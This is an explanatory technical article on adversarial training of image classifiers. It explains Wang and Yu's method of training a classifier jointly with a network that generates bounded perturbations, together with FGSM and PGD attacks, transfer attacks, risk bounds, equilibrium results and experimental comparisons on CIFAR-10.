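# Training a robust classifier jointly with a network that generates adversarial perturbations

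## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and generative adversarial networks

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "7", to a picture. Classifiers that do well on ordinary test pictures often mislabel deliberately altered ones, even when the alteration is too small for a person to notice. A common remedy is adversarial training, which creates altered pictures during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. In most versions, a fixed search procedure computes each alteration. In *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, Wang and Yu (2019) instead used a second neural network, the generator, to produce the alterations. They trained it together with the classifier, so that each network learns against the current state of the other. They took the idea from generative adversarial networks, a method for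 producing artificial images.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, in the most harmful direction available, so that a model gives a wrong answer. The change is called the perturbation and written $\delta$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a well-known demonstration in which a perturbation changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, gave to a photograph. The perturbation moved each pixel value by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

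Without a limit on $\delta$ the attacker's task is trivial, since replacing the cat with a dog would count. Most work in this area therefore sets a budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to any one pixel value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The symbol on the left is the max norm, the largest absolute entry of $\delta$. All pixels may change at once, each by at most $\varepsilon$.

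The most common budget for small colour photographs is 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and programs usually divide these by 255 to get numbers between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range, so a mid-grey of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. Some papers leave out the division and write the same budget as $\varepsilon = 8$. On MNIST, a standard set of small grey-scale pictures of handwritten digits, the usual budget is 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 76 levels. Changes of that size are plainly visible, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, so a person can still read them.

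Perturbation budgets can be compared only if the pixel values are on the same scale. Wang and Yu feed their networks pixel values between −1 and 1, so the MNIST budget of 0.3, set for values between 0 and 1, becomes 0.6. Budgets also have a meaningful upper limit, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. An attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label. They were criticising an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which only a weak attack could have produced.

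Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple calculation to explain why such small changes can have a large effect. Take a unit that multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. This increase grows with $n$ even though no input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so thousands of negligible changes can add up to a large one. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

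### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

The two attacks that matter most here use the classifier's loss, $\ell(D_\theta(x), y)$, where $D_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is the picture and $y$ is its correct label. The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, while an attack keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

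The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(D_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full budget in that direction, however steeply the loss rises. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no perturbation within the budget could raise it more. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM caused one network to mislabel 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

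The loss does bend, however, and a direction that is right at the original picture may be wrong a few grey levels away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and computing the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(D_\theta(x^t), y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any pixel value that has left the budget to the nearest allowed value. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with $\varepsilon = 8$, $\alpha = 2$ and seven steps.

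Suppose that, with those settings, a pixel value was 100 in the original picture and is 107 after some earlier steps. The attacker runs the current picture through the classifier and computes the loss (a forward pass), then works back through the layers to get the gradient for every pixel value (a backward pass). If the gradient for this value is positive, the value goes up by 2, to 109. The budget only allows 92 to 108, so the projection puts it back to 108. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that implementations also clip values to between 0 and 255 to keep the image valid. The next iteration starts from the new picture. PGD usually begins at a random point inside the budget, and an attacker can run it several times from different points and keep the result that is worst for the classifier.

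PGD might still miss much more harmful perturbations within the allowed range. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do significantly better than PGD. The experiments support this conjecture but do not prove it, and the researchers conceded that isolated, more harmful perturbations could exist that gradient methods do not find.

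### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. The usual statement is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(D_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) \Big].$$

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation of each picture that maximises the current classifier's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the classifier to reduce its average loss on these perturbed pictures. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) had already formulated training this way before Mądry and colleagues paired it with PGD. Researchers still use this combination. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) gives the same formula and names multi-step PGD as the typical way to approximate the inner maximisation.

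Each training step replaces the pictures in a batch with their PGD-perturbed versions and then updates $\theta$ as usual. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, justifies ignoring how $\delta$ depends on $\theta$ if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the loss on perturbed pictures fell steadily during training.

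Training with PGD also guarantees less than solving the formula exactly would. If the inner maximum is small for a picture, no allowed perturbation of that picture does much harm. But PGD only finds some perturbation within the budget, whose loss may be below the true maximum. A classifier with a low loss against PGD can therefore still have a high loss on a perturbation that PGD missed.

The inner maximisation takes a lot of computation because no formula solves it. The loss has many separate peaks as a function of the pixels, so the trainer has to search separately for each picture, and every update of $\theta$ makes the previous answers out of date. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole classifier. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), training with $T$ steps needs $T+1$ such pairs per batch, where ordinary training needs one. *Adversarial Robustness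 Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) gives a finer count, in which an iteration with ten PGD steps takes as much computation as about 27 forward passes, against 3 for ordinary training. The ratio is about nine rather than eleven because the attack needs gradients only for the pixels and can skip those for the parameters. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that training a large CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps took about four days on one graphics card of the time.

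Using FGSM for the inner step reduces computation, but it can fail completely. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on plain FGSM perturbations at 8/255. It labelled 85% of the unperturbed test images correctly and 0% of the PGD-perturbed ones, because it had overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. Starting FGSM from a random point and slightly lengthening its step raised accuracy under PGD to 46% after 12 minutes of training. PGD training with the same software speed-ups reached 51% in 69 minutes. (The paper also compares 6 minutes of training with 80 hours, but most of that difference comes from the speed-ups and much less from the change of attack.) A classifier trained with a fast inner attack may therefore learn to resist only that attack. Using a generator that keeps changing during training is one way to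 try to avoid this, although training the generator also takes computation.

### White-box and transfer attacks

FGSM and PGD need the classifier's gradients, and therefore access to its parameters. Attacks that use this access are called white-box attacks. A black-box attacker doesn't have it and can at most submit images to the classifier and see its outputs.

Black-box attacks work because perturbations carry over between models. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on their own model and applies it to the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured how often this succeeds. They trained neural networks on separate parts of MNIST, and at least 49% of the adversarial examples made for one network also caused errors in another. They then attacked commercial services at Amazon and Google. With 800 queries to each,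 they collected labels for chosen inputs, trained a simple substitute model on those labels, and computed perturbations on the substitute. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96% of the resulting examples and Google's 89%. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that success varies with the models and the data, from a few percent of examples to almost all of them.

Which model supplies the perturbations makes a large difference to how robust a classifier looks. Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifier with seven-step PGD at $\varepsilon = 8$ from several sources:

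| Source of the perturbations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (unperturbed pictures) | 87.3% |
| A copy of the network with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| An independent copy with the same PGD training | 64.2% |
| The classifier itself (white-box) | 50.0% |

Testing only the ordinary copy would have made the attack look nearly harmless. A white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a transfer attack. When it does less, the likely cause is gradient masking, in which the classifier's gradients mislead the attack although harmful perturbations still exist. This matters particularly for Wang and Yu, whose main claim concerns black-box attacks.

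### From generating images to generating perturbations

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks that train against each other so that one of them learns to produce realistic data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an artificial image. The discriminator $D$ receives either a real image from the training set or an artificial one and returns the probability that it is real. They play the game

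$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

in which $D$ raises the total by telling real from artificial and $G$ lowers it by making artificial images that pass as real. Training alternates between updates of $D$ and updates of $G$. In theory, with networks of unlimited capacity, the game settles when the artificial images follow the same distribution as the real ones and $D$ returns ½ for everything. By then the discriminator has done its work, and users typically keep the generator and throw the discriminator away.

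Wang and Yu kept the two-player game of generative adversarial networks but changed what both networks do. Their generator outputs a perturbation instead of an image. The perturbation is an array the size of the picture, with entries between −1 and 1, which they multiply by $\varepsilon$ and add to the picture. This scaling keeps the perturbation within the budget, so no projection is necessary. Their discriminator is an ordinary image classifier, trained to minimize its classification loss while the generator is trained to maximize it. The goal is a robust classifier, but the trained generator is also useful because it can attack with a single forward pass and without the classifier's parameters.

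The generator takes over the inner maximisation in the min-max problem. PGD searches for a perturbation separately for each image, while the generator must use one set of parameters for all images. The generator is therefore a more restricted attacker than the min-max formula allows. Wang and Yu chose this restriction deliberately because it is closer to the position of a black-box attacker, who does not know the classifier's parameters.

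Several other defences with similar names also combine GANs with adversarial examples, but they work differently. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) trains a generator to produce clean images and uses it only at test time, when it searches for the generator output closest to the input image and passes that output to the classifier instead.

*Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2018) trains a generator and a discriminator together, but the generator makes artificial images, as in an ordinary GAN. The perturbations come from PGD, which alters the real images before they reach the discriminator.

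*GanDef* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019) generates perturbations with PGD rather than with a network. It adds a discriminator, which is trained to predict from the classifier's raw output scores whether the input was perturbed. The classifier is trained to produce scores that carry no information about the perturbation.

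## The objective that generator and classifier share

Wang and Yu train both networks on one quantity. The classifier's updates lower it and the generator's updates raise it. For training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the game is

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; F(\theta,\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(D_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(D_\theta(x_i + \varepsilon G_\phi(x_i)), y_i\big).$$

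Here $G_\phi$ is the generator with parameters $\phi$, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label.

The first sum is the clean loss, which keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary pictures. The generator does not affect it, so the inner maximisation involves only the second sum. The min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues has no clean term. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the perturbed pictures count. With $\lambda = 0$ the formula reduces to ordinary training, and with a very large $\lambda$ the clean pictures hardly matter. Wang and Yu kept $\lambda$ at 1 in their experiments.

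The second sum is the loss on the same pictures after the generator has altered them. The generator's last layer applies tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the layer below outputs 1.5 for a pixel value, tanh turns it into 0.905, and scaling by a budget of 8/255 then changes the pixel value by about 7.2 of the permitted 8 levels. But tanh flattens out near its limits. At a raw output of 3, its slope is about 1% of its slope at 0, so gradient ascent slows down as a perturbation nears the full budget. PGD avoids this slowdown because it uses only the sign of the gradient.

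### Clean risk, worst-case risk and generator risk

Wang and Yu explain the objective with three risks, each a total loss over the training set. The clean risk is the first sum above:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_i \ell\big(D_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

The worst-case risk allows the most harmful perturbation of each picture:

$$R_{adv}(\theta) = \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(D_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i\big).$$

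The generator risk allows only perturbations that a single generator can produce for all the pictures:

$$R_G(\theta) = \max_\phi \sum_i \ell\big(D_\theta(x_i + \varepsilon G_\phi(x_i)), y_i\big).$$

The generator risk can never exceed the worst-case risk. Take any setting of $\phi$. Because of the tanh layer, $\varepsilon G_\phi(x_i)$ lies within the budget, so it is one of the perturbations over which $R_{adv}$ takes its maximum for picture $i$. The loss it causes is therefore at most that maximum. Adding up over all pictures gives a total of at most $R_{adv}(\theta)$, and since this holds for every $\phi$, it holds for the best one. If the generator is also able to output zero everywhere, which it can do by setting its last weights to zero, then

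$$R(\theta) \le R_G(\theta) \le R_{adv}(\theta).$$

(None of the formulas clips the perturbed picture to valid pixel values. Anyone who compares a generator with PGD should clip both or neither, or the ordering may fail.)

Wang and Yu's classifier minimises $R + \lambda R_G$, where $R_G$ is a lower bound on the worst case. Minimising a lower bound does not guarantee that the worst case falls too, as minimising an upper bound would. $R_G$ can be small either because the classifier resists perturbations or because the generator is poor at finding effective ones. If the generator always outputs zero, $R_G$ equals $R$ and the classifier gets ordinary training.

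Wang and Yu argue that, except on simple data such as MNIST, the parameters that minimise $R_{adv}$ differ considerably from those that minimise $R$, so training against the full worst case reduces accuracy on clean data. They therefore accepted a weaker attacker that was still strong enough to be useful for training.

### A worked example with two points

A classifier with two inputs can be checked by hand. It computes the score $w \cdot x$ with weights $w = (2, -1)$ and predicts "+" if the score is positive. The data are two points, (0.3, 0.2) with label + and (−0.3, −0.2) with label −. Their scores are 0.4 and −0.4, so the classifier gets both right. The loss is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the score for a + point and the negated score for a − point. Both margins are 0.4, so the clean loss is 0.513 on each point.

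Suppose an attacker can move each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The most harmful change to the + point lowers the first coordinate, whose weight is positive, and raises the second, whose weight is negative. This perturbation, (−0.2, 0.2), lowers the score by 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and leaves a margin of −0.2. The most harmful perturbation for the − point is the opposite, (0.2, −0.2). A generator that receives no information about the point it perturbs has to use the same perturbation for both.

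| Perturbation | Loss on the + point | Loss on the − point | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| (−0.2, 0.2) on both points | 0.798 | 0.313 | 0.556 |
| (−0.2, 0.2) on the + point, (0.2, −0.2) on the − point | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.798 |

The shared perturbation pushes the − point further onto its correct side, which cancels most of the gain on the other point. The mean $R_G$ for this generator is 0.556, which no other shared perturbation exceeds, while the mean $R_{adv}$ is 0.798. A classifier trained against this generator would therefore face only a small part of the harm that adversarial perturbations can do.

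A generator that receives the point can close the gap. It only needs to output roughly (−1, 1) when the first coordinate is positive and (1, −1) when it is negative, which a very small network can learn. Its loss then comes as close to 0.798 on both points as tanh allows. (Later sections compare generators that receive the image, the label or random noise.)

### Capacity, lag and generalisation

In practice, a generator can fall short of the worst case because it has too little capacity, lags behind the classifier, or generalises poorly to new images. The generator without input had too little capacity. If no setting of $\phi$ produces the most harmful perturbation for every image, $R_G$ stays below $R_{adv}$ however long the generator trains.

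Lag arises because the classifier trains against the generator's current parameters, whose loss is at most $R_G$, rather than against the maximum over $\phi$. In the example, suppose the generator has learned the best perturbations for $w = (2, -1)$, which move the + point to (0.1, 0.4) and the − point to (−0.1, −0.4). A classifier that trains on these points will raise its second weight, since the second coordinate now separates them well. If it reaches $w = (2, 1)$, the generator's old perturbations cause a loss of only 0.437, because raising the second coordinate of the + point now helps the classifier. The worst case for the new weights is 0.598, which the generator could reach with time to adapt. Wang and Yu found in their experiments that when each network took one update at a time, the classifier tended to overpower the generator. Training settled at points where the generator seemed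 unable to improve but could have become stronger with more gradient steps. They responded by giving the generator several steps for each step of the classifier.

The generator may not generalise to images outside its training set. For example, the original classifier correctly gives a new + point at (−0.1, −0.7) a score of 0.5. A generator that bases its perturbation on the sign of the first coordinate adds (0.2, −0.2) to this point, as it does to the − point. This lowers the loss from 0.474 to 0.287, while another perturbation within the budget would have raised it to 0.744. A low loss under a trained generator is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is robust on test images.

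PGD also gives only a lower bound on $R_{adv}$, but it searches separately for each image using the classifier's current parameters. It therefore isn't limited by a generator's capacity, doesn't lag behind the classifier and doesn't need to generalise across images. Its bound falls below $R_{adv}$ when it takes too few steps or stops at a local maximum of the loss that is lower than the global one.

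Wang and Yu took a CIFAR-10 classifier from their joint training, held it fixed and trained generators to attack it, so the generators did not have to keep up with a changing classifier. The strongest generator cut the classifier's test accuracy from 91.08% to 53.68%, while ten-step PGD cut it to 44.28%. The difference of about nine points between the two attacks must come from the generator's limited capacity, imperfect training or poor generalisation, but the experiment does not separate these causes.

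### How far the generator resembles a black-box attacker

Wang and Yu also defend the restriction by arguing that it brings $R_G$ closer than $R_{adv}$ to the risk from black-box attacks, because the generator does not receive the classifier's parameters $\theta$ and has to use the same $\phi$ for every image.

Withholding $\theta$ means little, because the generator's training depends on it at every step. By the chain rule, the gradient that updates it is

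$$\nabla_\phi F = \lambda \varepsilon \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial G_\phi(x_i)}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x \ell\big(D_\theta(x_i'), y_i\big), \qquad x_i' = x_i + \varepsilon G_\phi(x_i).$$

The last factor is the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, the same white-box information that PGD uses. A black-box attacker could not compute this gradient for the target classifier. Over many updates, $\phi$ stores information about the classifier from these gradients. The definition of $R_G$ also lets $\phi$ depend on the classifier, because it chooses the best $\phi$ for a given $\theta$.

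This reading is consistent with how Wang and Yu label generator attacks in their tables. They describe the attack on the classifier used to train the generator as similar to a white-box attack, and attacks on other classifiers as similar to black-box attacks. The generator that cut its target classifier's accuracy to 53.68% cut accuracy only to 72.18% on a separately trained copy that differed only in its random seed, so a good part of what the generator had learned was specific to one set of parameters.

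A better reason is that the generator uses one $\phi$ for all images, so it has to rely on weaknesses that recur across images, and other classifiers may share them. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Adversarial Example Games*. They trained a generator jointly with a classifier, then used the generator to attack classifiers that were not involved in its training. On CIFAR-10, with targets of the same architecture but different training images, 87.0% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 84.0% for the best competing transfer attack. It was much less effective against a public classifier trained with PGD, whose error rose from 12.9% to 21.6%. Joint training can thus produce a strong black-box attacker, at least against undefended classifiers. These results do not establish that the jointly trained classifier resists other black-box attacks, which needs separate tests.

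Bose and colleagues also wrote their game in a different order. They maximise over generators first and minimise over classifiers second:

$$\max_\phi \min_\theta F(\theta,\phi) \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_\phi F(\theta,\phi).$$

On the left, the attacker commits to a generator, and the defender then chooses the classifier that best resists it. This is the situation of an attacker who doesn't know the classifier and wants a guarantee against even the best one. On the right, which is Wang and Yu's formula, the defender commits to a classifier first and the attacker adapts to it, as in a white-box attack. The inequality always holds because moving second is never a disadvantage. Wang and Yu's black-box reading would be exact if the two sides were equal, which depends on whether the game has an equilibrium.

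### Whether the game has an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game, it would be a classifier $\theta^*$ and a generator $\phi^*$ such that no other generator does more harm to $\theta^*$ and no other classifier does better against $\phi^*$. If such a pair exists, the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first. An equilibrium is pure if each player uses one fixed strategy, and mixed if a player may draw a strategy at random.

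If only the loss on perturbed points counts and the weights may not exceed 2 in size, the two-point example has a pure equilibrium. Suppose $w = (2, 1)$ and the generator lowers both coordinates of the + point by 0.2 and raises both coordinates of the − point by 0.2. The perturbed points are (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), and the loss on each is 0.598. The classifier cannot improve, since its first weight is at the limit and its second has no effect when the second coordinates are 0. The generator cannot improve, since both weights are positive and it moves both coordinates as far as it can. Without the limit on the weights there is no equilibrium, because a larger first weight always lowers the worst-case loss, which approaches zero without reaching it, so no best classifier exists.

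Bose and colleagues proved more generally that the two orders of play have the same value if the loss is convex in the classifier's output, the set of classifiers is convex, and the generator can be any measurable function that respects the budget. A set of classifiers is convex if averaging the outputs of any two gives another classifier in the set, as is true of the set of all functions and of linear classifiers on fixed features. For logistic regression, they also found the equilibrium explicitly, provided the optimal weights $w^*$ contain no zero. The generator shifts every point by $-y\,\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w^*)$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label. This is the rule used in the last row of the table. They stated that their proof does not cover networks with a fixed architecture, which do not form a convex set. They argued only that networks can approximate the equilibrium because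 networks can approximate any function.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that the game has no pure equilibrium under a different set of assumptions. There are two classes, and the loss is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The classifier may be the sign of any continuous function, data from both classes can occur everywhere in the input space, and the attacker incurs a small penalty either for each point moved or for the distance moved.

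The reasoning is easiest to follow when the attacker is penalized for each point it moves. It then moves only the points that it can push across the decision boundary. This empties a strip beside the boundary of every point that the classifier had labelled correctly, leaving only the few points of the other class. The classifier's best response is to relabel the strip, but the attack is then no longer the best one against the new classifier. The inequality between the two orders of play is therefore strict, so an attack designed for an unknown classifier is always weaker than one tailored to a known classifier.

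This result depends on penalizing the attacker's perturbations. Pinot and colleagues gave an example without a penalty, in which two classes have bell-shaped distributions on a line. The attacker moves every point towards the boundary by the full budget, the same boundary remains the best one, and the players are in equilibrium. Wang and Yu's generator also faces no penalty for its perturbations, and their loss is cross-entropy, so the theorem does not rule out an equilibrium in their game.

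With two classes, the 0/1 loss and no penalty on perturbations, a pure equilibrium exists in Euclidean space if the classifier may assign any region of the space to either class. Pydi and Jog (2022) proved this in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* for an attacker who may shift the whole data distribution as long as no part of it moves further than $\varepsilon$. This attacker may move the same image to several places with different probabilities.

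If the set of classifiers is smaller, randomness can help. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with points on a line. Half the data lie at 0 with label −, and a quarter each at −1 and 1 with label +. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier answers "+" only to the left of −½ and the other only to the right of ½. Under attack, each gets every point wrong. If the defender tosses a coin between the two for each input, the error rate falls from 1 to ¾, because an attacker who moves a point from 0 has to choose between −1 and 1, and either choice works only half the time. If the attacker always chose 1, the defender could switch to the first classifier and reduce the error to ½, so the attacker has to toss a coin too. Neither side can then gain by changing. The example depends on limiting the defender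 to these two classifiers, since one that always answers "−" would be wrong only half the time under any attack.

Meunier and colleagues' theorem extends well beyond this example, requiring a bounded loss that is upper semi-continuous in the input (it may jump up at a point but not down), such as the 0/1 loss for networks with continuous activations. If the defender can randomise over classifiers and the attacker over perturbations, the game has the same value whichever player moves first, and there are pairs of strategies arbitrarily close to equilibrium. An exact equilibrium exists if some mixture of classifiers attains the lowest possible risk, for instance when the parameter set is closed and bounded and the loss is lower semi-continuous in the parameters (it may jump down at a point but not up). In their CIFAR-10 experiments, mixtures of networks beat a single PGD-trained network by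 more than 1% in robust accuracy, but training even two networks took about four times as long.

With more than two classes, a defender may need a randomized classifier even when free to choose any classifier. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a three-class example in which every optimal classifier must assign each class a probability of one third at a certain point. With two classes, there is always an optimal classifier that is deterministic. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the two-class results do not carry over to it.

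None of these theorems describes Wang and Yu's game exactly, since their attacker is a network with limited capacity. A more general theorem by Glicksberg, which *DUEL* (2026) applies to another game between two networks, fits it better. By this theorem, a zero-sum game has a mixed equilibrium if both parameter sets are closed and bounded and the payoff is continuous. With continuous activations, $F$ is continuous in $\theta$ and $\phi$, so limiting the size of all weights would be enough. Wang and Yu use weight decay, which discourages large weights but sets no firm limit. Even with such a limit, the equilibrium would have each side choose its network at random, while Wang and Yu train one generator and one classifier and keep that single classifier. No theorem discussed here guarantees an equilibrium between a single generator and a single classifier.

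Robust training needs only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the classifier minimises the risk when the attacker moves second, rather than a Nash equilibrium. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that, for a related training problem, a Stackelberg equilibrium exists under weaker conditions than a Nash equilibrium, which also requires the loss to be convex in the classifier's parameters. For Wang and Yu's objective, a best classifier exists if the set of classifier weights is closed and bounded and $R_G$ is continuous.

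Finding an equilibrium is harder, and Bose and colleagues described convergence of gradient training for two such networks as an open question. Proofs of convergence exist for easier games. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025), for example, proves that a generator and a safety classifier for language models converge to an equilibrium, but it assumes the players can choose any probability distribution, which makes the game convex for one and concave for the other. Two networks that take alternating gradient steps have no such guarantee and may cycle, which is why Wang and Yu added a penalty to the classifier's loss.

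## Generators that see the image, the label or random noise

In the two-point example, a generator without information about the point could do only a small part of the possible harm. A generator's input therefore limits how strong its attacks on the classifier can be. Wang and Yu tried three inputs on CIFAR-10, none of which included the classifier's gradient: the image, its correct label, and a vector of random numbers.

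### Three inputs and one kind of decoder

Wang and Yu's CIFAR-10 generators differ mainly in how they fill an 8 by 8 grid of features. All of them then use nearly the same decoder to turn the grid into an image-sized array. The grid passes through six residual blocks (groups of layers that add their result to their input), and two further layers enlarge it to 32 by 32. A last layer reduces it to three colour channels, and tanh limits the values.

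The image generator has an encoder of three convolutional layers that shrink the picture to an 8 by 8 grid. Wang and Yu tested a narrow version with 8 filters in the first layer and a wide one with 64. The noise generator has no encoder and fills the grid with random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. At the default width of 64 filters, it needs 16,384 random numbers, about five times as many as the picture has values. The label generator uses a single layer to turn the label into a grid.

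The label generator has only ten possible inputs, so after training it produces only ten fixed perturbations, one per class. An attacker could run it once for each class, store the results and no longer need the network.

A chain of inequalities gives the most that each input allows. Write $\ell_i(\delta)$ for the classifier's loss on picture $i$ after adding $\delta$, and let every maximum run over perturbations within the budget. Then

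$$\mathbb{E}_z \sum_i \ell_i(\varepsilon G_\phi(z)) \;\le\; \max_\delta \sum_i \ell_i(\delta) \;\le\; \sum_c \max_\delta \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \ell_i(\delta) \;\le\; \sum_i \max_\delta \ell_i(\delta).$$

The first expression is the average loss that a noise generator causes. It cannot exceed the loss from the best universal perturbation, a single array added to every picture, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The third expression allows one perturbation for each class $c$ and is the most loss a label generator can cause. The last is the worst-case risk $R_{adv}$, which a large enough image generator could approach on the training set.

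Randomness gives the attacker no advantage against a fixed classifier, so the best generator that sees only random noise could output the same array every time and do just as well. Randomness can help only against a classifier that adapts, as the coin toss did in the game between two classifiers and an attacker.

### Attacks on a fixed classifier

Wang and Yu first trained each generator for 200,000 updates against an undefended classifier with fixed parameters. They then measured the test accuracy of that classifier and of a copy trained from a different random seed.

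| Generator | Accuracy of the target classifier | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.59% | 90.54% |
| Image, 8 filters | 31.07% | 41.40% |
| Image, 64 filters | 6.08% | 14.74% |
| Random noise | 45.27% | 58.68% |
| Label | 11.17% | 23.29% |

The noise, label and wide image generators rank in the order that the inequalities suggest. The narrow image generator does not fit this order, probably because it has too few filters to make use of the image. It has to infer the class from the pixels, while the label generator receives the class directly.

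The noise generator could probably have produced much stronger perturbations. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, optimised a single universal perturbation directly, without a generator. At a budget of 8 levels, it cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 95.2% to between 13% and 14% with three of the four optimisers they tried, and to 42.56% with plain gradient ascent. Their classifier was a much wider network than Wang and Yu's, so the comparison is only rough. They also noted that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attacker can raise the total loss by making the classifier extremely wrong on a few pictures instead of fooling it on many. Capping the loss on each picture made their attack on an ImageNet classifier more successful. Wang and Yu's generators maximise cross-entropy without a cap.

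The wide image generator was nearly as damaging as ten-step PGD, which left the target with 1.32% accuracy. It transferred better than PGD, leaving the copy with 14.74% accuracy, while PGD perturbations computed on the copy left the original with 22.88%. None of the four generators greatly lowered the accuracy of classifiers already trained to resist perturbations. The largest drop, from 89.21% to 82.43%, occurred when the label generator attacked a jointly trained classifier.

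### Joint training with each input

Wang and Yu next trained a new classifier together with each generator and attacked the results with FGSM and ten-step PGD.

| Generator used in training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD transferred from an ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 8 filters | 88.70% | 67.28% | 33.56% | 74.15% |
| Image, 64 filters | 89.10% | 67.05% | 33.38% | 74.40% |
| Random noise | 89.73% | 69.43% | 35.16% | 76.02% |
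| Label | 88.72% | 67.09% | 37.70% | 77.80% |

The generators had differed by 39 points in the damage they did to a fixed classifier, but the classifiers trained against them differ by only about 4 points under PGD. The strongest attacker even produced the lowest PGD accuracy, if only by a hair. Wang and Yu found this slightly surprising. They conjectured that, because the decoders are so similar, all four games settle at saddle points of similar quality. (A saddle point here is a pair of parameter settings that neither network can improve by a small change of its own.)

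The conjecture is plausible because the decoder determines which patterns a generator can easily produce, and classifiers trained against the same family of patterns in all four games should become similarly robust. However, Wang and Yu did not test it by changing the decoder while keeping the input the same.

Another possible reason is that the classifier is fixed in one experiment and changes in the other. Against a fixed classifier, the generator has 200,000 updates to learn how the most harmful pattern varies from picture to picture. In joint training it lags behind the changing classifier, so what it learns about individual pictures soon goes out of date. A generator with only ten patterns to adjust may keep up more easily. This would fit the label generator's small lead under PGD, but Wang and Yu give only one figure per variant, so the lead could also be chance.

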